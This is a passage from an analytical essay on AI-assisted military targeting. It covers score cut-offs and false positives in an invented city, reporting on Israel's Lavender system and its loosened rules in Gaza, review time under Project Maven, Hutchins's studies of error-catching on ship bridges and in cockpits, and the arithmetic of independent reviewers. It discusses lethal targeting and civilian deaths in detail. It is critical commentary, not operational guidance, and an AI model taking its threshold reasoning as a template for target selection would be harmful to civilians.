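With an error rate of 2 percent, more than half of the names on the loose list are wrong, because the other 98,000 people outnumber the fighters by 49 to one. The last column matters most to anyone thinking of loosening the cut-off, because the names this adds are wrong much more often than those on either list as a whole. The loose setting adds about two and a half wrong names for each additional fighter.

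A single accuracy figure would not show any of this. The strict setting classifies 98.7 percent of the city correctly and the loose one 97.8 percent. A program that flagged nobody would score 98 percent, more than the loose setting.

A commander who saw the table, considered what happens to people on the list, and picked a column would have made one judgment covering thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory allows for this. The choice would also depend on the review that follows. If reviewers could remove four in five of the wrong names without losing any fighters, loosening would add 294 mistakes instead of 1,470, and a reasonable person might accept that.

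The cut-off may not be chosen so deliberately. An engineer could leave it at whatever value scored best in testing. Or a commander could ask for more targets without mentioning scores, and an operator could lower the cut-off to supply them. The commander would have judged that the force needed more strikes, and the operator that the order required more names. Neither would have weighed 600 fighters against 1,470 other people. The reviewer who receives name number 3,000 cannot make up for that, and may not know that the cut-off has changed.

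### Lavender and Gospel

Israeli forces used Gospel in Gaza to mark buildings and other structures, and Lavender to mark individuals. The main account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They said that Lavender was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people.

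About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the system's picks by hand and found 90 percent correct. The army then let officers act on its lists without examining the reasons or the raw intelligence. For junior suspects, the only remaining check was the 20-second one that the person was a man. That check could not catch a mistake one officer described as common, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to a son or an older brother.

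The number of people Lavender wrongly marked could be well above 3,700, the figure obtained by applying the sample's 10 percent error rate to all 37,000 people marked. The sample tested the list as it stood at the time, and a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". As in the invented city, the names that a lower threshold adds are likely to include a larger share of errors than those already on the list.

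The 90 percent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They were checking for affiliation with Hamas. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used the term as loosely, they would have counted a civil defence worker on the list as a correct identification.

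Other early decisions did not involve the score. The officers said the army limited how many civilians they could kill alongside a junior suspect, to 15 by one account and 20 by another. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The lower limit made attacks difficult, he said, because they could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The army could change these limits without changing the software. Another officer said that when the pace of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people, on his own initiative, to a system that tracked when suspects came home. In retrospect, this seemed to him a serious decision. It may have mattered more for some of those people than anything a reviewer did afterwards.

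B. also gave the best argument for working this way. Everyone in the operations rooms had lost people on 7 October 2023, when Hamas led an attack that killed around 1,200 people in Israel. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A cut-off that somebody sets calmly and then leaves alone might well be fairer than thousands of separate decisions by grieving people. But by B.'s own account, superiors shouted for more targets and this cut-off was lowered.

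### The army's denial and the later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army had confirmed as eligible for attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

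A year later, the army described the tool a little differently. It told reporters for The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that Lavender takes a defined set of sources and then "creates a recommendation for who the intelligence officer should look into". It added that the machine follows rules and that only a human can create a target. The two descriptions can both be true if Lavender recommends people by fixed rules instead of a learned score, but somebody still wrote the rule that determines whose name comes up.

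There is some evidence for a learned score. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a machine that rated people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, but he stressed that people of flesh and blood make the decisions. In a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, three people familiar with the systems also described a score. They said that changing phones often or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise it.

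The later investigations focus less on the machine than on the people who set its limits. The Post's sources said that before the war, a Lavender prediction needed support from two pieces of human intelligence, and that the army cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked with no corroboration. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation. Senior commanders received reports that did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from those of human sources, so they could not have applied a stricter standard to the algorithm's findings.

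*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024, The New York Times) describes an order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October. The order let mid-ranking officers strike the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The new definition of a target included lookouts, as well as money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. The next day, another order capped the number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day, and the leadership removed the cap two days later. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and checked the orders with officers familiar with them, so the evidence about the orders is considerably firmer than the evidence about how Lavender works.

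Kingsley also found that standards varied by unit. Some officers confirmed that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The army replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

The score that officers accepted may have varied too. Chris Daniels, a former British army officer who works at a machine-learning company, told The National that the required confidence might be 95 percent for a low-value target and as low as 60 percent for a high-value one. His account is second-hand, but it shows how much moral judgment can go into choosing a cut-off. By the formula in the previous section, setting the bar at 95 percent means treating a mistaken killing as 19 times as bad as a correct one is good,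 while setting it at 60 percent means treating it as one and a half times as bad. If the harm of a mistake is the same in both cases, whoever set those bars valued killing the high-value target nearly 13 times as much as killing the low-value one. This also assumes that a score of 60 means a 60 percent chance, which can be relied on only if somebody has checked the scores against real cases.

Counting the people near a target involved another cut-off. A soldier told the Post that his unit used software to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. According to the NZ Herald text, the program used mobile phone signals to estimate what share of a district's residents remained, and showed a green light for a building at 25 percent occupancy or less. A green light was enough to send the building to a commander for a decision. A block that normally houses 200 people could get a green light with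 50 of them inside, and the method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died.

Katrina Manson, whose book on Project Maven was a source for CSIS, takes a similar view of where responsibility for the thresholds lies. In GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026), she treats the gap between Israeli and American tolerance for civilian deaths as a question of policy as much as technology. US officials told her that Israel had not broken the laws of armed conflict but had gone much further towards autonomous processes than the United States ever had.

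Critics reply that policy and software are hard to separate. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) discusses an analysis which concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that rapid target generation made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The critics have a point. An order to strike tens of thousands of junior fighters at home would have had little effect if the army had been able to find only a few dozen of them, and the software made it possible to supply the names that the order required.

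Several important facts remain in dispute. Outsiders do not know whether Lavender is a learned model or a set of database queries, how many strikes rested on it alone, or whether senior officers approved of that. Nobody has published the internal check behind the 90 percent figure. The strikes may not provide a better check, because officers told Kingsley that the army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its own reviews. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, notes that nobody can fully test the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. The army does accept that it changed its rules of engagement after 7 October. It also does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

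### Twenty people and two thousand

Someone also decides how many files each reviewer gets, and the best-known figure on the subject comes from the US Army. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. It reports that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history.

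The comparison between the Iraq cell and the Scarlet Dragon teams is also easy to misread, because the Iraq cell worked in a real war, with an enemy who hid and civilians who moved about, while the Scarlet Dragon teams started with simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco leaves out the details of the system because it was still in operational use, and she does not define "performance" or give error rates for either cell. She reports that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. A team judged that way would have more reason to make the process faster than to find out how often it was wrong.

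The staff numbers may not cover the same work either. At least 21 companies helped develop the software, and it uses images and data that people elsewhere collect. People outside the targeting cell may now do some of the work that its staff once did.

People tend to drop the caveats when they repeat the claim. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's study, cited it in 2026 when it wrote that the corps had accomplished with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. CSET also argued that similar tools could speed up ammunition supply and air sortie planning "while maintaining quality and human judgement". This forecast is about two other processes and does not add a second measurement of targeting.

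Probasco writes that Army leaders have a further goal of making a thousand high-quality decisions in an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. She does not say how many people would make them. If the same 20 people did, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Minutes per target

The average time available for each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each one works, divided by the number of targets. In a hypothetical headquarters, 20 reviewers each work 12 hours without breaks and have 1,000 targets to review. That is 240 hours of work, or 14.4 minutes per target. If two people must review every target, each has 7.2 minutes. If only one person reviews each target but 100 difficult ones take an hour each, the other 900 get just over nine minutes each.

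The cut-off also affects how long reviewers can spend on each name. Those 20 reviewers would have about eight and a half minutes per name for the 1,690 names on the invented city's strict list, but less than four minutes per name for the 3,760 on the loose list. Whoever loosens the cut-off therefore gives reviewers a worse list and less than half as much time to check each name for mistakes.

In the war with Iran, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The pace was highest at the start. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* cites claims of over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and adds that the United States had not previously conducted precision strikes at this rate in its modern history. Central Command had reported 5,500 targets struck by 11 March, and the average for the remaining 26 days was a little under 300 a day.

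Reviewing each of 340 targets for four hours would take about 113 people, each working a 12-hour shift, and a large command could find that many. A cell of 20 working the same shift could spend 42 minutes on each target. On the opening day, giving each target four hours would have taken more than 330 reviewers, or fewer if officers had prepared files beforehand. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets or for how long, and RUSI says it is unclear how much human oversight the AI functions receive. Maven is attractive because it saves staff, but reviews would get shorter if commanders took that saving as a reason to assign fewer reviewers.

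### Whether the time saved goes to scrutiny

Supporters of these tools reasonably reply that much of the old work was clerical, and that people who no longer have to do it can spend longer on the evidence. Probasco notes that errors could also enter the manual process at many points.

The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each target used to take an hour, with 50 minutes of clerical work and ten of weighing the evidence. The 20 reviewers could handle 240 targets a day. Software then cuts the clerical work to five minutes. If headquarters still asks for 240 targets, reviewers can spend 55 minutes weighing the evidence for each one. If it asks for 960, they have ten minutes, as before, but handle four times as many targets. At 1,600, they have only four minutes. The software makes all three workloads possible, and a commander chooses among them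 by deciding how many targets to ask for.

There is little evidence that commanders use the time AI saves to decide on more targets rather than to spend longer on each. In Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, one senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it, or 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. What he did in practice may differ, but he measured the improvement by the number of decisions, not the time given to each.

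The Israeli record is mixed. Kingsley reports that several elite intelligence units had more time to look for small numbers of senior leaders. In the most careful cases, officers hacked a target's phone to hear who was nearby, or spent more than an hour tracing the phones of other people in the building. Technology could therefore improve scrutiny, but officers hunting junior fighters early in the war often lacked time for these methods, and five officers said that superiors encouraged many officers to propose a set number of targets each day. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* reports that Israel's signals intelligence unit recruited more Arabic-speaking analysts after the October attack, some of them to evaluate and criticise its AI systems. This is the clearest sign of effort going back into checking, although it involved new staff rather than time saved by the software.

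A headquarters could fairly easily collect better evidence by recording how long reviewers spent on each file before and after it adopted the software, and how many approved files turned out to be wrong. Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli army has published such figures.

It also matters which tasks people count as clerical. Phoning residents to check whether they are at home would probably look like a delay on a chart of the process. The soldier who described the traffic-light program told the Post that the army might have done this if it had not had AI, and in the NZ Herald text he says it would have taken far longer but been more accurate.

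## Distributed cognition: how bridge teams and cockpits divide the work of thinking

Much of a navigation team's work on the bridge of a navy ship also looks clerical. One sailor reads out a number, another writes it down and repeats it, and a third uses it to draw a line on a chart. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins spent years watching such teams and came to think that these exchanges were a form of thinking that the team did together. In *distributed cognition*, as this is called, people and their tools share the steps of a mental task, and the result depends on how the steps connect as well as on each person's ability. Hutchins's work bears on targeting because it shows in detail how people who pass information along a chain catch one another's mistakes.

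Hutchins came to the subject partly by chance. In November 1980, he recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he was aboard a US Navy ship to find out what its steam plant operators knew, and he spent most of a day on the bridge as the ship came in from the Pacific to Seattle. He asked about a whole team what psychologists ask about one mind: what information it holds, in what form, and what turns one form into another. These questions are in some ways easier to answer for a team, because an observer can't see inside a sailor's head but can use a tape recorder to follow a number from a telescopic sight to a logbook and onto a chart.

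### One position fix

Close to land, the ship in Hutchins's book used a navigation team of up to ten people, who worked out its position about every three minutes. Two bearing takers stood on either side of the ship, each with a telescopic sight linked to the gyrocompass, which points to true north. When the signal came over the intercom, they sighted three landmarks the team had already chosen, such as a lighthouse, a water tower and the end of a pier. They read off each landmark's *bearing*, its direction in degrees clockwise from north, and reported it over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who wrote it in a log and repeated it aloud. Next to the recorder, the plotter set each bearing on a tool like a protractor and drew a line on the chart through the landmark, and the ship had to be somewhere on that line.

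Two bearings give a position even if one is wrong, because their lines still cross at a point. A third bearing lets the plotter detect the error. If all three bearings are good, the lines form a small triangle, and if one is bad, the triangle is larger. For a landmark three nautical miles away, an error of one degree moves the line by about 100 metres at the ship, and an error of ten degrees moves it by nearly a kilometre. The plotter can see the mistake on the chart without first suspecting that anyone has made one.

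Hutchins and the psychologist Colleen Seifert later studied how these teams handle mistakes. *Learning from Error* reports that all the teams they observed did the job satisfactorily, but close study showed surprisingly high rates of error. The teams caught and corrected virtually all of those errors before the errors left the team. The paper gives no counts, so "virtually all" rests on Seifert and Hutchins's judgment, although they could check recordings from three ships.

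They also asked what it takes to catch an error. Somebody must be able to see or hear it, know enough to recognise it, and be paying attention. It also helps if that person thinks about the work differently from whoever made the mistake. To a bearing taker, a bearing may be only three digits on a scale, so 274 looks as reasonable as 247. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction, and a wrong bearing produces a line that misses the point where the other two bearing lines cross.

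Seifert and Hutchins considered giving bearing takers a display of the full compass circle, so that they would also think in directions and catch more of their own slips. But they noted that someone who knows roughly what the answer should be may read the scale to match. The plotter would then get readings with fewer errors but less independence, a problem the next section takes up.

Sailors start by gathering readings and move on to recording and plotting them as they gain skill, so their careers follow the same path as the information. Seifert and Hutchins found no sign that anyone had planned this. The plotter has usually worked as a bearing taker, has often produced the same kinds of strange readings, and so can guess the cause when one arrives.

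Hutchins uses the term *horizon of observation* for the part of the others' work that each member of a bridge team can see and hear. The bearings come over an intercom, the recorder repeats them aloud and the chart lies open on a table, so several people notice each step without being asked to check it. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, adds that members can also step into each other's work.

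In one of Seifert and Hutchins's examples, a novice was asked at noon how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour at 1600. He marked off four hours' sailing from the harbour entrance. A more experienced sailor who was watching told him that a ship due back by 1600 would not go that far. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ship was already an hour out. It would need three more hours to reach the novice's mark and would not get home until 1900. He should have set aside one hour for covering the distance already sailed, then split the other three evenly between going further west and coming back, so that the ship turned at 1330. The experienced sailor saw the dividers moving across the chart and could tell that the novice had answered an easier question, which was how far the ship could sail from harbour in four hours. Someone who received only the final answer might have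 known that it was wrong but would have had more trouble explaining why.

These arrangements have drawbacks. An open intercom distracts people, and training everyone in the neighbouring jobs takes time. Some ships employ an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the work but does none of the calculation, which leaves one fewer person to do it. Under a heavy workload, tired people make more errors and have less attention to spare for catching other people's. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify these trade-offs, and the right balance for a targeting staff is no easier to calculate.

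### When the compass failed

Hutchins also studied what a team did when its gyrocompass stopped working near harbour. The bearing takers could still measure the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, called the relative bearing, but they could no longer read a direction from north. The team had to calculate it:

true bearing = relative bearing + magnetic compass heading + deviation + variation

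Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation corrects for the difference between magnetic and true north. If a lighthouse is 40 degrees to the right of the bow, the compass reads 350, deviation is 2 and variation is 14, the sum is 406. Subtracting a full circle of 360 gives a true bearing of 46 degrees.

Working out the bearings of three landmarks separately takes nine additions per fix. But the last three terms are the same for all bearings taken at the same moment, so a team that adds those together first needs only five additions. Dividing the work well can therefore make it much lighter, but the team had no plan for how to divide it.

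Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, found that the new division of labour arose without anyone reflecting on it. Each person adjusted to what seemed to be the task at hand, and the others adjusted in turn. He concluded that the organisation had found the solution before any of its members had. This may mean only that people settled into a routine before they could describe it, but they could do so only because they could still do the arithmetic that the compass had been doing for them. A targeting staff whose software failed in the middle of a campaign would likewise need people who could still build a file by hand.

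### A cockpit's memory for speeds

A bridge team can divide its work among several people, but an airliner has two pilots. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins shows how much of the pilots' shared work depends on objects. Hutchins, a pilot who had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit, describes one task in a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet.

As the aircraft slows to land, the crew must extend panels on the wings, called slats and flaps, to keep enough lift. The wing may stall if they extend them too late, and the air strains the panels if they extend them too early. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still time, the pilot who is not flying reads the weight from a cockpit panel and opens a booklet to the card for the nearest weight. In Hutchins's illustration, the cockpit panel shows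 121,600 pounds, and the card for 122,000 gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed is 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees.

The pilot props the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The other pilot repeats them, and each slides four markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of a dial. Later, as the needle nears a marker, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting. The other should check that the speed is right before moving the flap handle. At 500 feet, the pilot not flying calls out something like "plus four, seven down", meaning the plane is four knots too fast and descending at 700 feet a minute.

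By then, neither pilot needs to remember 152. Pilots call the markers a memory aid, but Hutchins argues that they don't help a pilot remember. Instead of remembering a number, the crew can see whether a needle has reached a marker, so he says that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. The card, the spoken number and the marker also have different weaknesses. A spoken number is gone in a second but leaves the listener's eyes free, while a marker stays in place through interruptions that would make a person forget.

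Different parts of this repetition protect against different mistakes. If the pilot opens the booklet at the wrong card, the spoken speeds, the repeated ones and all eight markers can agree and still be wrong, so comparing the two dials would not reveal the error. Each card also shows the weight for which its speeds are correct, so either pilot can check for this error at any time by comparing that weight with the aircraft's actual weight, displayed on a panel a few inches above the card.

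Some of the safeguards were unplanned. Hutchins thinks the rule that one pilot calls for the flaps and the other moves the handle probably began as a way to let the first pilot keep both hands on the controls, with the second look at the speed as a side effect. Pilots had also noticed that one orange marker on the dial was about ten knots wide at its base, so they could tell whether they were within five knots of the target by whether the needle touched it. An engineer who had written the specifications for a similar instrument on Boeing jets told Hutchins that they did not state the width of the base. A designer who replaced the dial using only the official description of its purpose could have removed this check without knowing that pilots used it.

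### Taking one person out of the middle

The same thing could happen in the room where staff prepare the file on the warehouse near the port. In the old arrangement, one analyst studied the pictures of the trucks. A second combined them with intercepted calls and source reports, and wrote the line "active, rockets probable". A third person, at the next desk, worked out how to strike the building. Software now does the second analyst's job.

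Officially, that job was to combine reports, and the software may do it faster and more thoroughly. But the second analyst also used to ask across the room whether there was anything newer than the spring pictures, and the strike planner, who overheard, learned that the pictures were from the spring. The software receives the same pictures as files, so nobody asks the question aloud. It may well record the date in a field, but the planner now has to think to look for it.

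The second analyst had probably also studied pictures for a few years and learned how often pipes under a tarpaulin are mistaken for rockets. Software trained on thousands of such pictures might judge them better. If it doesn't, the people who work immediately before and after it may struggle to notice, since neither has ever done the second analyst's job.

The loss of the training route takes longest to appear. In the first year after the change, the supervisors are people who once combined reports by hand, and they can tell when a summary looks too neat. Ten years later, their successors will have learned the work by reading the software's summaries. A trial in the first year would therefore test the software with supervisors who have experience their successors will lack, and the results could look better than those the headquarters will achieve later.

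A shared map also has advantages. It can show the warehouse to a lawyer in another building and an imagery specialist on another continent, neither of whom could have overheard anything in the old room. The record remains available after the shift ends. People can work without half listening to their neighbours, which matters when everyone is tired. The system could also give everyone a wider horizon of observation than any room did, provided it displays the sources, their dates and what it left out. If it displays only "active, rockets probable", users can't check the basis for that assessment, just as pilots can't check that the speeds on a speed card suit their aircraft when the card omits the weight.

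These are predictions from ships and cockpits, and the public descriptions of Maven cover its functions, not which of its users can overhear one another. Navigators also have checks that a targeting staff may lack. A ship's team takes another fix three minutes later, and the size of the triangle formed by its three lines of position shows how closely they agree. With a file on a warehouse, the first clear sign of an error may be the damage. Navigators also agree on what a right answer is. Hutchins's teams were solving a problem of calculation, and a staff could not use their methods to decide how much risk to the clinic two streets away is acceptable.

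### Drone crews and the wider chain

People can observe much of each other's work without sharing a room. For his 2011 MIT thesis, *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft*, Air Force fighter pilot Timothy Cullen studied how Reaper drone crews find and kill targets. He describes how people in different places represent, change and pass on information, which Hutchins had studied on the bridge. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Predatory networks*, which summarises the thesis at length, Cullen interviewed 97 people, including 50 pilots and 26 sensor operators, and observed training flights. Parts of the published thesis are blacked out.

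The early crews of the Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, knew little about the missions they flew. During flights over Bosnia in the 1990s, they worked in a control station that was not allowed to handle classified information. A planning cell in a tent outside received a list of 50 to 300 places to photograph and handled communication with everyone else. The crew talked to the cell by telephone or through the tent flaps. About a dozen analysts in the United States received the video, but at lower quality than people in the region did. Cullen calls the crew of that period "a passive source of data".

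Later crews talked by voice or in secure chat rooms with commanders, military lawyers, image analysts and soldiers on the ground. After the Air Force began flying the missions from Nevada in 2003, a single intelligence coordinator inside the control station replaced the tent. Air Force commanders travelled to Iraq and Afghanistan to get to know the troops the aircraft supported. Geographical Imaginations quotes Cullen's finding that the crews themselves pushed for much of this change. They wanted more than a data link; they wanted a dialogue with people whose messages they could anticipate, understand and evaluate.

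People thousands of miles apart can, with effort, rebuild some of what a bridge team gets by standing together. Cullen describes how the work changed, though, not whether the crews made fewer mistakes. The crews also had mixed motives, because gathering pictures had low status and helping to assess threats had more. Once the aircraft carried missiles, one squadron began to call the camera a "targeting pod", as fighter crews do. People who join a conversation because they want to take part in strikes may not be the best placed to argue against a strike, a problem discussed in a later section on military crews.

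The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof applies a similar idea to targeting as a whole. In her work on human control, including a 2019 doctoral thesis on the distributed conduct of war, she argues that the debate about autonomous weapons focuses too much on the person who releases the weapon. A pilot who drops a guided bomb on coordinates supplied by planners may never see the building and contributes little beyond the release. Analysts, lawyers and planners exercised most of the control days earlier. If she is right, people who worry about human control should look at least as closely at software that drafts the target file as at software that flies the aircraft.

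### Pfaff's measures of fit

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to apply these ideas to military AI. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel who directs the Army War College's research department and press, watched the 18th Airborne Corps experiment with AI in targeting over four years. He argues that AI redistributes cognition across people, models, data, screens and institutions, rather than simply speeding up a headquarters. In his account, machines sort and correlate information while the staff spends more time testing what it means. He admits that the old system in his comparison is a deliberate straw man. As the previous section found, it is unclear whether staff spend the time they save on testing.

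Pfaff's best argument concerns trust. A good record is a reason to trust software that spots tanks, because people can look at the pictures and count its mistakes. But when software proposes a plan, or an explanation of what the enemy intends, nobody can check the proposal beforehand. The outcome may not show whether the proposal was good either, since a plan that failed may still have been the best one available. Pfaff therefore wants to assess three kinds of *fit*, meaning how well the whole arrangement of people and tools suits the fight it is in.

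*Representational fit* is about the picture people receive. For the warehouse, it would cover whether the display is accurate and up to date, shows the right amount of detail, and makes the uncertainty visible. *Inferential fit* is about the explanations built on that picture. Staff would score rival explanations for the trucks, such as rockets, pipes or furniture, by how well each accounts for the evidence, agrees with what else they know, and helps the commander decide. Pfaff's third kind, *output and adaptability fit*, covers whether the resulting decisions are good and whether the people and the software learn from what happens next. Commanders and staffs would repeat all the scoring in every cycle and watch the trend.

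This is closer to Hutchins's approach than the usual test of a model on its own, because a good detector with a bad screen would score badly. Pfaff also gives a warning that applies to the lost training route. He retells a story from the philosopher Tommaso Bertolotti about the Natufians, an ancient people who learned that a gazelle herd needs only a few males and so hunted the males, taking the largest first. Although each hunt went well, the gazelles shrank over the generations until the herd was hardly worth hunting.

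The measures themselves are less convincing, partly because Pfaff offers them as suggestions and reports no trial. One of the few that yields a definite number is the F1 score, which he suggests for judging how well a model detects anomalies. It combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

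In the invented city of the previous section, the strict cut-off has a precision of 71 percent and a recall of 60 percent, for an F1 of 0.65. The loose cut-off has a precision of 48 percent and a recall of 90 percent, for an F1 of 0.63. A staff that went by these scores would see almost no difference between the two settings, although the loose one wrongly flags four times as many people. F1 gives wrong flags and misses the same weight, which may be reasonable when looking for odd patterns in vehicle traffic but isn't for a list of people to kill.

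Fit in general poses a similar difficulty. Pfaff says a system's fit is good enough if it is better than any competitor's, as with animals in the wild. A headquarters could pass that test by adapting faster than the enemy, even if it regularly hit the wrong buildings. He says designers should build in legal and ethical limits, but none of his thirteen metrics measures civilian harm as such, so a commander who used them would have to add one that does.

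### Whether a system can know anything

Hutchins described cockpits as remembering, and he applied the same reasoning to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. According to Pfaff, Hutchins held that the room knows Chinese even though the man does not. Many people find that hard to believe, and they could object to the idea of a remembering cockpit for the same reason.

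As Pfaff explains, the philosophers Ronald Giere and Barton Moffatt accepted that a system can produce knowledge but held that only people can have it, whether they took part in the work or read a report of it afterwards. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads but can do it with pencil and paper. The person and the paper together do something the person alone could not, but it doesn't follow that the paper knows the answer, or that some larger being made of person and paper does. In his later writing, Giere took the same view of responsibility, which he thought belonged to the people in a system and not to the system.

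Pfaff finds this appealing but thinks it solves one problem by creating another. In older systems, people could at least understand how the parts worked together. The man in Searle's room understands the rule book, even though he doesn't understand the Chinese characters. With a large machine-learning model, nobody may be able to follow the steps, so it is unclear what entitles the person at the end to say "I know".

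Pfaff has found a real problem, but it does not refute Giere. The problem is whether a person has good enough grounds for a belief, and even when the grounds are poor, only the person, not the equipment, holds the belief. A person can also have good grounds without following every step. People learn the temperature from thermometers they could not build, and Pfaff himself writes that commanders do not need a full explanation of their tools. They do need some reason to think that the tool works in the present case. The pilot in the MD-80 has one, because the weight is on the card. A commander who reads "active, rockets probable" with no date or source may have been told something true, but does not have enough grounds to know it.

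Giere's version also keeps what matters in Hutchins's studies. The bridge team catches errors because of how its members are trained and placed, whether or not we say that the bridge thinks. An investigator can therefore look for the cause of a bad strike in how the team was arranged, such as nobody being placed to overhear a question, and still hold people responsible, including those who chose the arrangement. If we said that the system itself knew things, the investigator might be tempted to blame the system and look no further.

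It is harder to decide what commanders should be expected to know. Pfaff points out that they now answer for what they should have known, and that this standard may discourage them from using software they cannot fully understand. If they answered only for what they were able to know, they could use the software's opacity as an excuse. But what they are able to know depends partly on how the software is designed. If the screen doesn't show the date of the newest picture, for example, a commander can later claim not to have known it.

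## When a further check catches errors

A commander with no time to examine a file can ask two reviewers to examine it, one after the other. Airlines and hospitals use the same method, reasonably expecting one person to catch what another missed. It works best when the two people make different mistakes. A check is *independent* if its mistakes do not tend to coincide with those of the steps before it.

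### The arithmetic of two reviewers

In an invented case, analysts nominate 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. Two reviewers examine every file, and each catches 80 percent of the wrong targets. If one reviewer's misses have no connection with the other's, the shares missed multiply:

wrong targets that pass = 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8

One reviewer would have let four through, so the extra person prevents about three wrong strikes.

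Now suppose that ten of the 20 errors come from one outdated database record, which still lists ten sheds as rocket stores although the rocket force moved out years ago. Both reviewers trust the database, so they will pass all ten sheds however carefully they work. They will also pass an average of 0.4 errors from the other ten, for a total of 10.4. In its account of the Minab strike, the Arms Control Association describes a similarly outdated record, which a later section examines.

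The reviewers may also check less carefully because each knows the other is checking. If each then catches only 60 percent of the wrong targets they see, 3.2 of the 20 wrong targets pass (20 × 0.4 × 0.4).

| Reviewers | Wrong targets that pass, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| One, catching 80% | 4 |
| Two, independent, catching 80% each | 0.8 |
| Two, with ten errors from a record both trust | 10.4 |
| Three, with ten errors from a record all trust | 10.08 |
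| Two, relaxed, catching 60% each | 3.2 |

A third reviewer who trusts the same database would catch almost none of the errors caused by the stale record. If a reviewer ignored the database, checked only this week's pictures, and caught seven of the ten sheds and nothing else, the total number of missed errors would fall from 10.4 to 3.4. When two reviewers are both less careful, together they catch barely more errors than one careful person, and they catch fewer if each catches less than about 55 percent.

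Reviewers' misses are rarely completely independent, even when the reviewers never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose two reviewers each miss 5 percent of ten easy errors and 35 percent of ten hard ones. Each still misses 20 percent on average, but 1.25 wrong targets would be expected to pass both reviewers, instead of the 0.8 expected if their misses were independent.

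A headquarters could not find the stale record by comparing its reviewers' results. A standard method, which ecologists use to count fish, estimates a total from two independent searches by multiplying the number each found and dividing by the number both found. Independent reviewers would each find 16 errors, with 12.8 in common on average, and 16 × 16 ÷ 12.8 gives the correct total of 20. With the stale record, each would find eight errors, with 6.4 in common, so the estimate would be only ten and the headquarters would wrongly conclude that its reviewers had caught nearly everything.

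Extra checks also stop strikes on correct targets. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 980 correct targets, one reviewer rejects 49 and two together reject about 96. Some of the rejected targets may be rockets that later hit the port.

### Whether people relax when someone else is checking

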